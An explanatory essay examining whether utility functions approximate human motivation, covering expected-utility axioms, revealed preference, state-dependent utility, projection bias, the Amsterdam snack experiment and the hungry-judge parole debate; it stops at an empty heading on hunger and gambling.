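# Whether utility functions approximate human motivation when hunger, mood and surroundings change behaviour

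## What it means to say that people have a utility function

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the person chooses the available outcome with the highest number. If Ana's function gives cake 1.0 and salad 0.8, she always chooses cake over salad. The idea belongs to rational choice theory, the view that people act to satisfy their preferences as far as they can. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise that view at length but grant that it has been wildly successful. It underlies modern economics and has spread to sociology, law and cognitive science, and to computer programs that infer what people want from what they do.

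Ana may pass up the cake, though, after a large lunch, in a bad mood, or when the salad is closer to the till. Hunger, thirst, tiredness and mood are internal states, meaning conditions of a person that can change. Context is anything in a person's internal state or surroundings that changes a choice without changing the options. A fixed utility function, whose numbers depend only on the outcome, gives cake the same number before and after lunch. How much that matters depends on which of several things people mean by a utility function.

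### From preferences to numbers

To prefer one option to another, in the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is to take it to be more desirable or more worthy of choice. Decision theorists write $A \preceq B$ when a person considers B at least as good as A, $A \prec B$ when she considers B strictly better, and $A \sim B$ when she is indifferent. They usually ask two things of these comparisons:

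- Completeness: for any A and B, either $A \preceq B$ or $B \preceq A$. The person can compare every pair.
- Transitivity: if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$.

Completeness is easy to doubt when the options differ in kind. The encyclopedia's example compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it is not obvious that everyone can rank those outcomes. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Ana finds salad at least as good as cake and soup at least as good as salad, yet strictly prefers cake to soup. If she has cake, she will swap it for salad, swap the salad for soup, and then pay a little to get the cake back, so she ends up with the same cake and less money.

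For a finite set of options, preferences are complete and transitive if and only if there is a function $u$ such that $u(A) \le u(B)$ exactly when $A \preceq B$. This function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its values matters, so cake at 1.0 and salad at 0.8 represent the same preference as cake at 100 and salad at 3. The choice of numbers makes no difference when outcomes are certain, but it makes averages meaningless. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 preserves the order of the outcomes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

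In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but her preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

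This only works if people weigh lotteries by their averages, and von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow that. Write $\{pA, (1-p)C\}$ for the lottery that yields A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. Besides completeness and transitivity they needed two axioms:

- Continuity: if $A \preceq B \preceq C$, there is some $p$ between 0 and 1 with $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \sim B$. No outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it outweighs every gain.
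- Independence: if $A \preceq B$, then for any C and any $p$, $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \preceq \{pB, (1-p)C\}$. Mixing the same thing into both sides does not reverse a preference.

The theorem is that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that, for any lotteries L and M,

$$L \preceq M \iff \sum_k p_k\,u(O_k) \le \sum_k q_k\,u(O_k)$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities with which L and M yield outcome $O_k$. In words, the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except that one may replace $u$ by $au + b$ with $a$ positive, as in the change of holiday scales above.

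### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to people who satisfy its axioms, and there are well-known cases where people do not. The economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous one in the 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. If both options instead pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, many of the same people switch to the gamble on $2,500.

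Those two choices cannot both maximise expected utility. Taking the certain money implies

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

once the 66 shared tickets drop out of the comparison, and the later switch implies the same inequality with the sign reversed. No assignment of numbers to the three sums of money satisfies both. The violated axiom is independence, and people who choose this way often have a sensible-sounding reason: with $2,400 guaranteed, even a 1% risk of going home with nothing looks foolish.

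The theorem also doesn't show that anybody's brain computes the numbers. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* states that rational decision makers merely act as if they maximise expected utility. They need not have the concept. Someone could satisfy the axioms through habit or long deliberation, and the same $u$ would represent her preferences either way.

The theorem also concerns only a single preference relation, which is probably its most important limitation for hunger and mood. It does not require Ana's preferences at noon to match her preferences at two o'clock, so she could satisfy all four axioms at both times with two different utility functions. The philosopher Tim van Gelder complained in 1995 that theories in this tradition treat utilities as static and have no good account of how or why they change. Kaj Sotala quotes the complaint in *Applying utility functions to humans considered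 harmful* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong.

### A summary of choices or a cause of them

Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory in 1938, hoping to rid economics of utility, which economists widely thought unmeasurable, and to work from conditions on choices alone. As Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), the project instead produced tools for deriving utility functions. Houthakker showed in 1950 that if a person's choices meet suitable consistency conditions, some utility function yields demand with the same properties, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct such functions from a finite set of choices. Economists now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to forecast choices among new options.

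Beck separates this toolkit from two claims that often accompany it. The first is that economists should use people's choices as evidence and ignore brain data and verbal reports. The second is that preferences are just patterns of choice, so to say that Ana prefers cake to salad is just to say that she picks cake in certain circumstances where salad is available. On this second view, a utility function is a summary of choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in a line quoted by Hausman (2012) in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, say that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. Completeness then follows automatically, because a person who has to choose always chooses something.

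Most philosophers of economics reject revealed preference theory, which treats a preference as nothing but a pattern in choices, for two main reasons. First, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream, anyone who concludes that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. Second, if a preference is just a pattern in choices, it cannot explain them, because "she chose cake because she prefers it" only means "she chose cake because she chose it". Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls the theory completely untenable and takes preferences to be a person's own overall judgements of how the options compare, which are states of mind that can cause choices.

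The view still has defenders, such as Johanna Thoma, who argues that it lets economists stay neutral about psychological processes and apply one theory to people who decide in different ways. Beck replies that economists can keep both advantages while treating preferences as real mental states, provided they identify preferences by their causal role and leave open what plays that role. Thoma also describes someone who drinks coffee one day but tea the next, because she wants steady nerves for an important meeting. To fit both choices into one consistent ordering, an economist has to describe the options in as much detail as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma doubts that preferences over options described in such detail are the ordinary desires people cite to explain their choices.

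If Ana's utility function is a summary of her choices, her switch from cake to salad at lunch is just one more choice to include, but if it is a cause of them, something in her has changed that researchers can look for.

### Choice noise

People also vary for no visible reason. Choice noise is random variation in choice, and researchers usually model it so that better options win more often but not always. The most common version in machine learning is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

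$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of option $i$ and $\tau$ is the amount of noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write the rule with a "rationality parameter" $\beta$, which is $1/\tau$. If cake has a utility of 1.0 and salad 0.8, and the noise is 0.5, cake's score is $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and salad's is $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$, so Ana picks cake about 60% of the time. This rises to 88% at noise 0.1 and falls to nearly 50% at noise 5.

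How often Ana picks each dish depends only on the gap between the utilities divided by the noise, so a record of her choosing cake 60% of the time fits a small gap with little noise as well as a large gap with a lot. In this model, adding a third dish doesn't change the odds between the original two. If soup is added with a utility of 0.8, cake drops to about 43% of choices, but Ana still picks it about one and a half times as often as salad. Whether real people choose this way has to be tested.

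Random utility models, an alternative to softmax, add random disturbances to the utilities and assume that the person chooses the option with the highest result. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the size of the disturbance as a limit of discernibility, a gap in utility below which the person has trouble telling the options apart. The paper also describes a model in which the person may decline to rank options that close, because forcing a choice produces errors in the data.

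Noise of this kind cannot represent a pattern in someone's choices. Suppose Ana takes the salad on 40% of days, mostly when she has already eaten. A fixed function with softmax noise can match her overall rate, but it misses the effect of having eaten. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same criticism of noisy models in general, arguing that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways that random error does not account for.

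### Three senses of "approximates motivation"

The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* calls the hypothesis that humans have a utility function vague and context-dependent. I think much of the vagueness comes from the word "approximates".

 A function can approximate Ana's motivation in any of three senses, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

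A utility function may predict a person's choices. We can test this by comparing its forecasts with those of rival models, using choices that weren't used to fit it. A function can pass this test even if we know nothing about what goes on inside the person. Much of the case for utility in economics rests on this kind of predictive success. In the discussion under Sotala's post, one commenter points to the prediction that people buy less of a good when its price rises, and Sotala concedes that the simple model is sometimes useful.

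Saying that a person has a utility function may mean that the function describes what drives her choices. Wolfgang Schwarz uses "utility" this way in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where it covers everything that motivates a person, consciously or not, including bodily cravings, moral commitments, terror and love. To support this claim, researchers would have to find something in the person that rises and falls with the function's values, and show that changing it changes what she chooses.

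A utility function may also describe what a person wants, in the sense that she can act against it and regret what she did. Suppose Ana is trying to eat less sugar but chooses cake over salad at five o'clock, when she is hungry. The function that best predicts her choice gives cake the higher number, yet she may sincerely say that she wanted the salad. Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistent decisions as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have preferred without the distortion. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* calls this practice preference purification and criticises it. The method requires a judgement about whether Ana was mistaken when she took the cake or when she decided to eat less sugar, and her choices alone do not settle that.

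### The argument against utility functions

The case that hunger, mood and surroundings make against utility functions has three premises:

1. Small bodily and environmental changes alter what people do.
2. A fixed utility function cannot reflect this.
3. A function enlarged to reflect it needs as much detail as the mind that produces the behaviour.

The conclusion is that the only adequate model is a single running model of the whole cognitive architecture, meaning the parts of the mind (perception, memory, goals, action selection) and how they interact. Sotala makes a similar but weaker claim. He accepts that an "insanely complex utility function" could in principle model a person's preferences, and doubts only that it is the most useful of the many possible models.

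To show that small changes in hunger, mood or setting alter behaviour, experimenters have to vary one of them while keeping the options the same, and report how much choices change. The change also has to be larger than chance would produce. If fifty hungry people and fifty fed people each choose cake with probability 0.6, the share choosing cake will still differ between the groups by ten percentage points or more about one time in three.

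A fixed utility function has one number for cake whatever Ana's state, but a shift in her choices counts against such a function only if her beliefs stayed the same (unlike Sam's about the wasabi) and cake eaten hungry is the same outcome as cake eaten full. The claim about fixed functions therefore isn't settled by definition alone. Because the question is about approximation, it also matters how badly a fixed function fails and how one measures the failure. If Ana picks cake 70% of the time when hungry and 50% when fed, and is hungry half the time, a forecaster who always guesses "cake" is right 60% of the time. A forecaster who knows when she is hungry can't guess correctly any more often. Knowing her hunger improves the score only when one scores the predicted probabilities, 70% and 50% against a flat 60%.

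The argument depends mostly on the premise about detail, which needs evidence about how the influences on choice combine. Schwarz imagines that psychologists find 23 distinct factors behind our motivation, in an intricate network of inhibition and reinforcement, and he would still model the whole network with a single utility function that is neutral about the underlying mechanism. Suppose each factor is either present or absent. If their effects add up, 23 weights per option are enough, but if every combination has its own effect, a full table needs $2^{23}$ entries per option, more than eight million. So a defender of the premise has to show that the influences interact heavily, and that no short list of variables, such as hours since the last meal, predicts nearly as well as the full set. The conclusion also requires a working model of the whole architecture that beats the enlarged function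 at the same task, whether that task is predicting Ana's choices, describing what drives them or stating what she wants.

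## Adding hunger and mood to the utility function

The standard way to repair a fixed utility function is to make it depend on the person's internal state. Economists replace $u(x)$ with $u(x,s)$, where $x$ is the outcome and $s$ is the state, and call the result state-dependent utility. Suppose hunger raises Ana's utility for cake from 1.0 to 1.3, while her utility for salad stays at 0.8. With the noise at 0.5, the softmax rule predicts that she picks cake about 73% of the time when hungry and 60% otherwise.

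Suppose an economist doesn't know when Ana is hungry, and fits a fixed function to a record with equal numbers of both kinds of day. The best-fitting function gives cake a utility of about 1.14 and predicts that she takes it on about 66% of days. This matches her average, but is off by six or seven percentage points for each kind of day. The average prediction also holds only while the mix of days stays the same. If Ana starts skipping breakfast and arrives hungry every day, she will take cake 73% of the time, but the fixed function will still predict 66%.

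An error of this size is hard to notice. After a hundred lunches, if Ana was hungry at half of them, her record would typically be only about 2.7 times as probable under the state-dependent function as under the fixed one. After three hundred, the ratio would be about 19.

We also can't tell from her record whether hunger raises cake's utility, lowers salad's or makes her choices less noisy. Adding 0.3 to cake predicts the same choices as subtracting 0.3 from salad, because only the difference between them matters. Leaving both utilities unchanged and cutting the noise from 0.5 to 0.2 also gives 73%. We could test these explanations by offering her cake or fruit, supposing that fruit is worth 0.6 to her whether or not she is hungry. On hungry days she should pick cake 80% of the time if hunger raises cake's utility, 69% if it lowers salad's, and 88% if it reduces noise.

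### Separating what Ana wants from what she expects

Economists use state-dependent utility mostly for choices under uncertainty, where a "state" is any way the world might turn out, such as rain or illness. Ana's hunger at one o'clock is a state in this sense if she has to order lunch at nine. Let $p(s)$ be the probability she gives to state $s$, and $f(s)$ what a plan gives her in that state. The plan's expected utility is

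$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s),s)$$

Probabilities and utilities enter this sum only as products, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. The two rows below give Ana different probabilities and utilities, but the products are all the same. For cake on a hungry day, for example, $0.5 \times 1.30$ and $0.565 \times 1.15$ both come to 0.65.

| | Chance of hunger | Cake, hungry | Cake, fed | Salad, hungry | Salad, fed |
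| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger improves cake | 50% | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hunger spoils salad | 56.5% | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

If Ana always takes the plan with the highest expected utility, both rows predict the same choice between any two plans. For example, both predict that she prefers a cake voucher valid only if she is hungry to one valid only if she is fed. An economist who watches her choose the first voucher can't tell whether she enjoys cake more when hungry or just thinks she will probably be hungry.

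The usual solution is to assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Anscombe and Aumann (1963) used this assumption to separate the products of probability and utility into their two factors. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that the assumption substantially reduces generality. For hunger, it rules out the effect we want to study. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) instead derives probabilities and utilities without restricting how preferences in one state relate to preferences in another.

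Drèze and Rustichini's survey, *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, concludes that observable choices do not identify the probabilities when chance alone determines the state. This suggests using hypothetical preferences, such as which voucher Ana would take if her chance of hunger were exactly 50%. The survey also covers people who can influence the state through unobserved actions, as Ana can by skipping breakfast. The theory then needs a set of possible probabilities for each state instead of a single one.

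Choosing the wrong row does no harm until something changes. Suppose a dietitian convinces Ana that her chance of hunger is 50%. If hunger improves cake, she already believed that, so she still prefers the hungry-day voucher. If hunger spoils salad, she stops caring which voucher she gets. In *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, Grant and Karni (2002) analyse a similar problem, in which one person designs an incentive contract for another. If the designer relies on probabilities and utilities that fit the other person's choices but aren't the real ones, the contract can lead that person to act against the designer's interests.

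### Keeping tastes fixed and changing the inputs

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, keep the utility function fixed and explain variation in behaviour by other factors. They propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. In their theory, people get utility from "commodities", which they produce themselves from purchased goods, time and skills.

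Their main example comes from Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker write the utility function as $U(M,Z)$, where $M$ is music appreciation and $Z$ is everything else. The listener produces appreciation according to

$$M = M(t, S)$$

where $t$ is time spent on music and $S$ is a stock of skill built up by past listening. As $S$ grows, each hour yields more appreciation, so appreciation costs less time and the listener consumes more of it. The function $U$ never changes.

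Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces how much of the commodity, euphoria, a dose produces. If a unit of euphoria takes one dose at first and two doses later, a user who cuts back from four units to three goes from four doses to six. Heroin use rises like this only if demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that people cut back proportionally less than its price rises. Stigler and Becker conclude that a tax should reduce addicts' use less for harmful addictions than for beneficial ones like music.

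Under the same treatment, Ana would want something like relief from hunger, and a slice of cake would supply more of it on an empty stomach. If $g(x,s)$ is how much of this dish $x$ supplies in state $s$, her utility is $U(g(x,s))$, which is $u(x,s)$ written differently. The two versions make the same predictions about her lunch unless separate evidence, such as how much a slice reduces hunger, restricts $g$.

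Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and say that economists should judge it by how useful its results are. Their argument is mostly about method. Economists who assume fixed tastes have to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes instead of ending the explanation at "her tastes changed". This is a reasonable research rule, but it is not evidence that tastes stay fixed when people get hungry.

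### Choosing a menu before knowing one's tastes

Sometimes people choose before they know what state they will be in. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices among sets of options from which a person will later pick one. Under a fixed utility function a menu is exactly as good as its best item, so adding a worse item never helps. If tastes depend on a state that the person doesn't yet know, the value of a menu $A$ becomes

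$$V(A) = \sum_s p(s)\,\max_{x \in A} u(x,s)$$

Suppose that after a large breakfast cake is worth only 0.5 to Ana, against 0.8 for salad, while on hungry days cake is worth 1.3. In the morning she thinks both kinds of day equally likely, and she has to reserve a table. A canteen with only cake is worth 0.9 to her, one with only salad is worth 0.8, and one with both is worth $(1.3 + 0.8)/2 = 1.05$. If she would pay extra for the canteen with both, she is acting as if she is uncertain about her future tastes, and an economist can learn this before seeing a single lunch. (Someone who saw only the lunches, without knowing what she had for breakfast, could mistake the variation for random utility.)

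Kreps's theorem shows that preferences of this kind fit a model in which people are uncertain about their tastes. But the states are subjective, and the earlier problem with products returns. Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that the standard versions of the model can't distinguish tastes from beliefs. He avoids this problem by letting people's choices between menus also depend on objective states. For example, an economist could compare the canteens Ana reserves on mornings with and without a breakfast meeting.

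### When a utility function fits everything

These repairs all add something that can vary, and with enough variation any behaviour maximises some utility function. The discussion under Sotala's *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* includes an explicit method for constructing such a function. In the post, Sotala complains that even decision field theory, the more realistic alternative he describes, treats payoffs as constant over time, which he says we know to be untrue.

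A commenter called timtyler replied that almost any working model of an agent converts easily into a utility-based one:

1. Run the original model to find out what the agent will do next.
2. List every action available at that moment.
3. Give the predicted action a utility of 1 and every other action 0.
4. Choose the action with the highest utility.

The new model does whatever the old one did. timtyler concluded from this that a human utility function, which Sotala had called "insanely complex", need only be slightly more complex than the simplest model of the person.

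Other commenters objected that utilities belong to outcomes rather than to decisions. In the comments on a later post, *Humans don't generally have utility functions*, someone called it "cheating" to attach payoffs directly to actions. A more serious complaint in the discussion of Sotala's post was that you can't work out the utilities until you know what the agent did, so the function makes no predictions and "is not a model at all". I would say instead that the converted model predicts Ana's lunches as well as the original does, but the ones and zeros contribute nothing to the predictions.

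Sotala asked for a case where the conversion is useful. timtyler answered that utility functions can describe any computable agent, so they let us compare different kinds of agents, such as a human and a machine. That is a fair defence of utility functions in general, but it doesn't help this one. If two converted agents each assign a utility of 1 to whatever they do, comparing their utility functions doesn't show what either wants or how either would behave elsewhere.

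Adding states to a utility function reduces the behaviour it rules out. A person who chooses cake or salad at each of ten lunches can produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different records. Ignoring noise and ties, a fixed function allows two of them, all cake or all salad. If the function has one hungry state and one fed state, and we know which days were which, it allows four. Each further state doubles the number, so a function with a separate state for every day allows all 1,024. One commenter on the later post suggested that people have utility functions that change quickly because of trivial things, but conceded that in the long term this is nearly indistinguishable from having none.

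Even a model with only two states can fit any choice if we assign the states after seeing what people chose. Suppose hungry people want cake and fed people want salad, and an economist decides that Ana "must have been hungry" whenever she takes cake. The model then also fits all 1,024 records.

So $u(x,s)$ fixes the utility function only if it has few state variables compared with the number of choices it explains, and if we can measure those variables before the choice, as we can with hours since the last meal. The values it assigns must also hold in new situations. If hunger adds 0.3 to cake when the alternative is salad, it should add 0.3 when the alternative is fruit, and Ana should then choose cake over fruit on 80% of hungry days. If we need a new number for every pair of dishes, the function only records choices she has already made.

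By this standard, Stigler and Becker's account of music succeeds if we measure musical skill from past hours of listening and use it to predict future listening, but fails if our only evidence that skill has grown is that people listen more. We can't measure Kreps's subjective states in advance, but we could measure Sadowski's objective ones.

### Predicting what one will want in another state

To value a menu, Kreps's model assumes that Ana knows what she would want in each state, even though she is unsure which state she will be in. Ahn and Sarver show how to check this assumption using both her choices between menus and her later choices from them. Their theory covers people who correctly anticipate their future choices and people who completely overlook some tastes they later turn out to have.

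Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that most people are somewhere in between. They understand the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the amount. For a person in state $s'$ who is predicting the utility of $c$ in state $s$, the formula is

$$\tilde u(c,s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s')$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the prediction is correct, and at $\alpha = 1$ the person expects her future tastes to be the same as her present ones. If Ana is hungry now, expects to be fed tomorrow and has an $\alpha$ of 0.5, she predicts that cake will be worth 1.15 to her, when it will actually be worth 1.0.

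The clearest evidence on hunger comes from Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*. They offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam, to be delivered at a set time one week later. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, coated nuts, Mars bars and Snickers bars. Half the employees chose just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people would be hungry. Within each half, the experimenters promised delivery after lunch to 50 people and in the late afternoon to the other 50. These percentages chose an unhealthy snack:

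| | Hungry at delivery | Fed at delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Fed when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Expected hunger raised the share choosing an unhealthy snack by 33 percentage points on average, so people took their future state into account. Present hunger raised it by 19 points, although it did not affect how hungry they would be a week later. Both effects were statistically significant, with no sign of an interaction. The main weakness is that the experimenters used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger, so some of the difference may reflect what people like to eat at five o'clock.

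We can roughly estimate $\alpha$ from these percentages using the softmax rule. If the 78% and 26% reflect people's true tastes when hungry and when fed, $\alpha$ is about 0.31 for hungry people choosing for a fed future and 0.44 for fed people choosing for a hungry one. With 50 people in each group, the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

The same pattern appears outside food. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who owned a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups got the direction of the difference right but underestimated its size. Participants were predicting each other's valuations, so this evidence is less direct than the snack experiment.

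Projection bias can also make people buy things they shouldn't. Suppose a coffee machine lasts 100 days, gives its owner an average of 1 unit of value per day, and costs the equivalent of 110 units, so it isn't worth buying. But on a morning when coffee seems worth 1.5 units, a shopper with an $\alpha$ of 0.4 values the machine at $100 + 0.4 \times 100 \times 0.5 = 120$ and buys it. A shopper in the opposite mood can wrongly decide against a machine worth buying, but she can come back another day, while returning a purchase is usually harder. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore expect people to buy too many durable goods on average.

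A single $\alpha$ is probably too simple. As Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge, it implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at predicting thirst and addiction. Their model also assumes that people are unaware of the bias, although many shoppers know not to buy food on an empty stomach. Still, the formula adds only one number to $u(x,s)$, and an experimenter can measure both the present state and the state at delivery.

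Misjudged hunger explains only part of the results of the snack experiment. The experimenters returned a week later and let everyone choose again. Among people who were fed on both occasions, the share taking an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to about 70%. Among those hungry both times, it rose from 78% to about 92%. These people could predict their later hunger from how hungry they were when they first chose, so Read and van Leeuwen attribute the change to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure.

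They illustrate this with a healthy option that yields 25 units of utility in the first period and 200 in the next, and an unhealthy one that yields 100 in each. If a person counts everything after the present at half its value, the unhealthy option wins when both are available now, by 150 to 125. If both are one period away, the healthy option wins by 112.5 to 100. Each option yields the same utilities in both comparisons, so $u(x,s)$ would not predict the switch even if it described hunger perfectly.

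Earlier plans seem to matter as well. Among people who were fed at delivery, about 82% of those who had first chosen while hungry took an unhealthy snack, compared with about 70% of those who had been fed when they first chose. After seeing the data, Read and van Leeuwen did a further analysis and suggested that people anchored on their earlier choice. If so, planning to eat an apple makes someone more likely to eat one, even though most people who planned to eat one changed their minds.

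## How much hunger changes human choices

The best-known evidence that hunger affects decisions unrelated to food comes from parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. Most of the prisoners were asking for parole, and the rest for a change to the terms of their parole or imprisonment. Each judge heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, in three sessions separated by breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch.

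The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of each session. This share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The decline also appears among similar prisoners. For men with a rehabilitation programme and no earlier prison terms, the judges granted between 52% and 63% of requests in the first three cases of a session, depending on how long the man had served, and between 9% and 27% in the last three. In the Amsterdam snack experiment, by comparison, hunger at the moment of choosing moved choices by 19 percentage points.

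### Were the judges hungry?

Danziger and colleagues did not measure hunger. A meal break also gives a judge a rest and may improve her mood, and their data can't separate these effects. They favoured mental depletion as the explanation, in which making many decisions in a row tires people and pushes them towards the easy default, here refusal. As evidence, they noted that favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones (7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2) and needed longer written verdicts (90 words, against 47).

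When a regression in "Extraneous factors in judicial decisions" included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This is weak evidence against hunger as the explanation, because hunger should depend on the time since the last meal, but the two measures are closely correlated.

Both explanations require that the cases heard late in a session were no weaker than the early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order was close to random because it depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers could not watch the other hearings, and the judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case.

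Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge from one of the panels, and came to the opposite conclusion. According to the interviews, prisoners without lawyers usually came last in each session and were less likely to get parole. The boards may also have tried to finish all the cases from one prison before stopping. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remains after controlling for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016), who summarises the exchange in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report how much of it remains.

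### A judge who never gets hungry

Glöckner then simulated a judge who makes no errors and never gets tired or hungry, to see whether she could produce the same graph:

1. Cases arrive in random order, and 36% of them merit a favourable ruling, which is the overall rate in the real data.
2. Favourable rulings take longer on average than unfavourable ones, by the amount that Danziger and colleagues reported.
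3. The judge has a rough time limit for each session. If she expects the next case to run past it, she takes her break and hears that case first afterwards.
4. Glöckner plots the share of favourable rulings at each position in the session, as Danziger and colleagues did.

The simulated share starts well above 36% and falls steeply towards the end of the session, much as in the real data. To see why, suppose the judge has 15 minutes left. Nearly any case still fits. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Among the cases she can still hear, the share of favourable rulings is therefore

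$$\frac{0.36 \times 0.12}{0.36 \times 0.12 + 0.64 \times 0.46} \approx 0.13$$

The cases a judge postpones are mostly long ones, which more often end favourably, so they raise the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session. Sessions full of quick refusals also contain more cases, so most rulings at late positions, such as tenth or twelfth, come from those sessions.

This explanation works only if the judge can guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file or from who the lawyer is. When Glöckner removed this foresight, so that the judge stopped only after a case had already run over, the decline disappeared. A smaller decline, of roughly 15%, returned when he added a slight correlation between successive rulings and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done.

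The simulation probably also exaggerates the effect of scheduling. The figures of 12% and 46% imply that case lengths had a standard deviation of about 2 minutes, but in the real data it was about 5. With a standard deviation of 5 minutes, about 27% of the cases that fit into the last five minutes would be favourable, instead of 13%. Scheduling could still explain a good part of the decline, especially together with the prisoners who had no lawyers, but it has not been shown to explain all of it.

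### An effect too large to be hunger

The fall from 65% to 5% between early and late rulings is a difference of about 1.96 standard deviations. The psychologist Lakens points out in a blog post that this is about the size of the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. He argues that if hunger affected our minds this much, everyone would already know. Schools would stop teaching before lunch, and driving then would be illegal. He concludes that we should dismiss the finding unless somebody can explain how such a large effect arises.

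Mental depletion is also an unlikely explanation, given the direct research on it. Glöckner cites a meta-analysis that estimated its effect at between −0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations. He also cites a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, which found an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

I find this argument convincing that hunger didn't cause the whole decline. It doesn't rule out a much smaller effect of, say, five percentage points, which the order of the cases and the timing of the breaks would hide.

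### Judges who fast for Ramadan

A later study of judges found the opposite effect. *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) covers about half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges over half a century. Courts assigned the cases at random, which removes the main objection to the parole study. The length of the daily fast also varies for reasons unrelated to the cases, because Ramadan moves through the seasons and daylight depends on latitude.

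Muslim judges acquitted more defendants during Ramadan, but non-Muslim judges did not. According to the news report *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), the increase averaged about 40%, and each additional hour of fasting made an acquittal about 10% more likely. These are relative increases, so a judge who normally acquits 20 of every 100 defendants would acquit about 28 during Ramadan. The lenient rulings do not seem to have been careless, since higher courts reversed fewer of them and reoffending did not rise.

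The comparison with non-Muslim judges rules out most explanations based on the time of year. It doesn't isolate hunger, because a fasting judge is also thirsty, may sleep at different hours, and is taking part in a religious practice that may itself encourage mercy. The effect of each extra hour of fasting is limited evidence about hunger, since a longer fast could strengthen all of these influences. Still, if going without food made judges harsher by anything like the amount in the parole data, it would be surprising for acquittals to rise with the length of the fast.

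### Hunger and gambling

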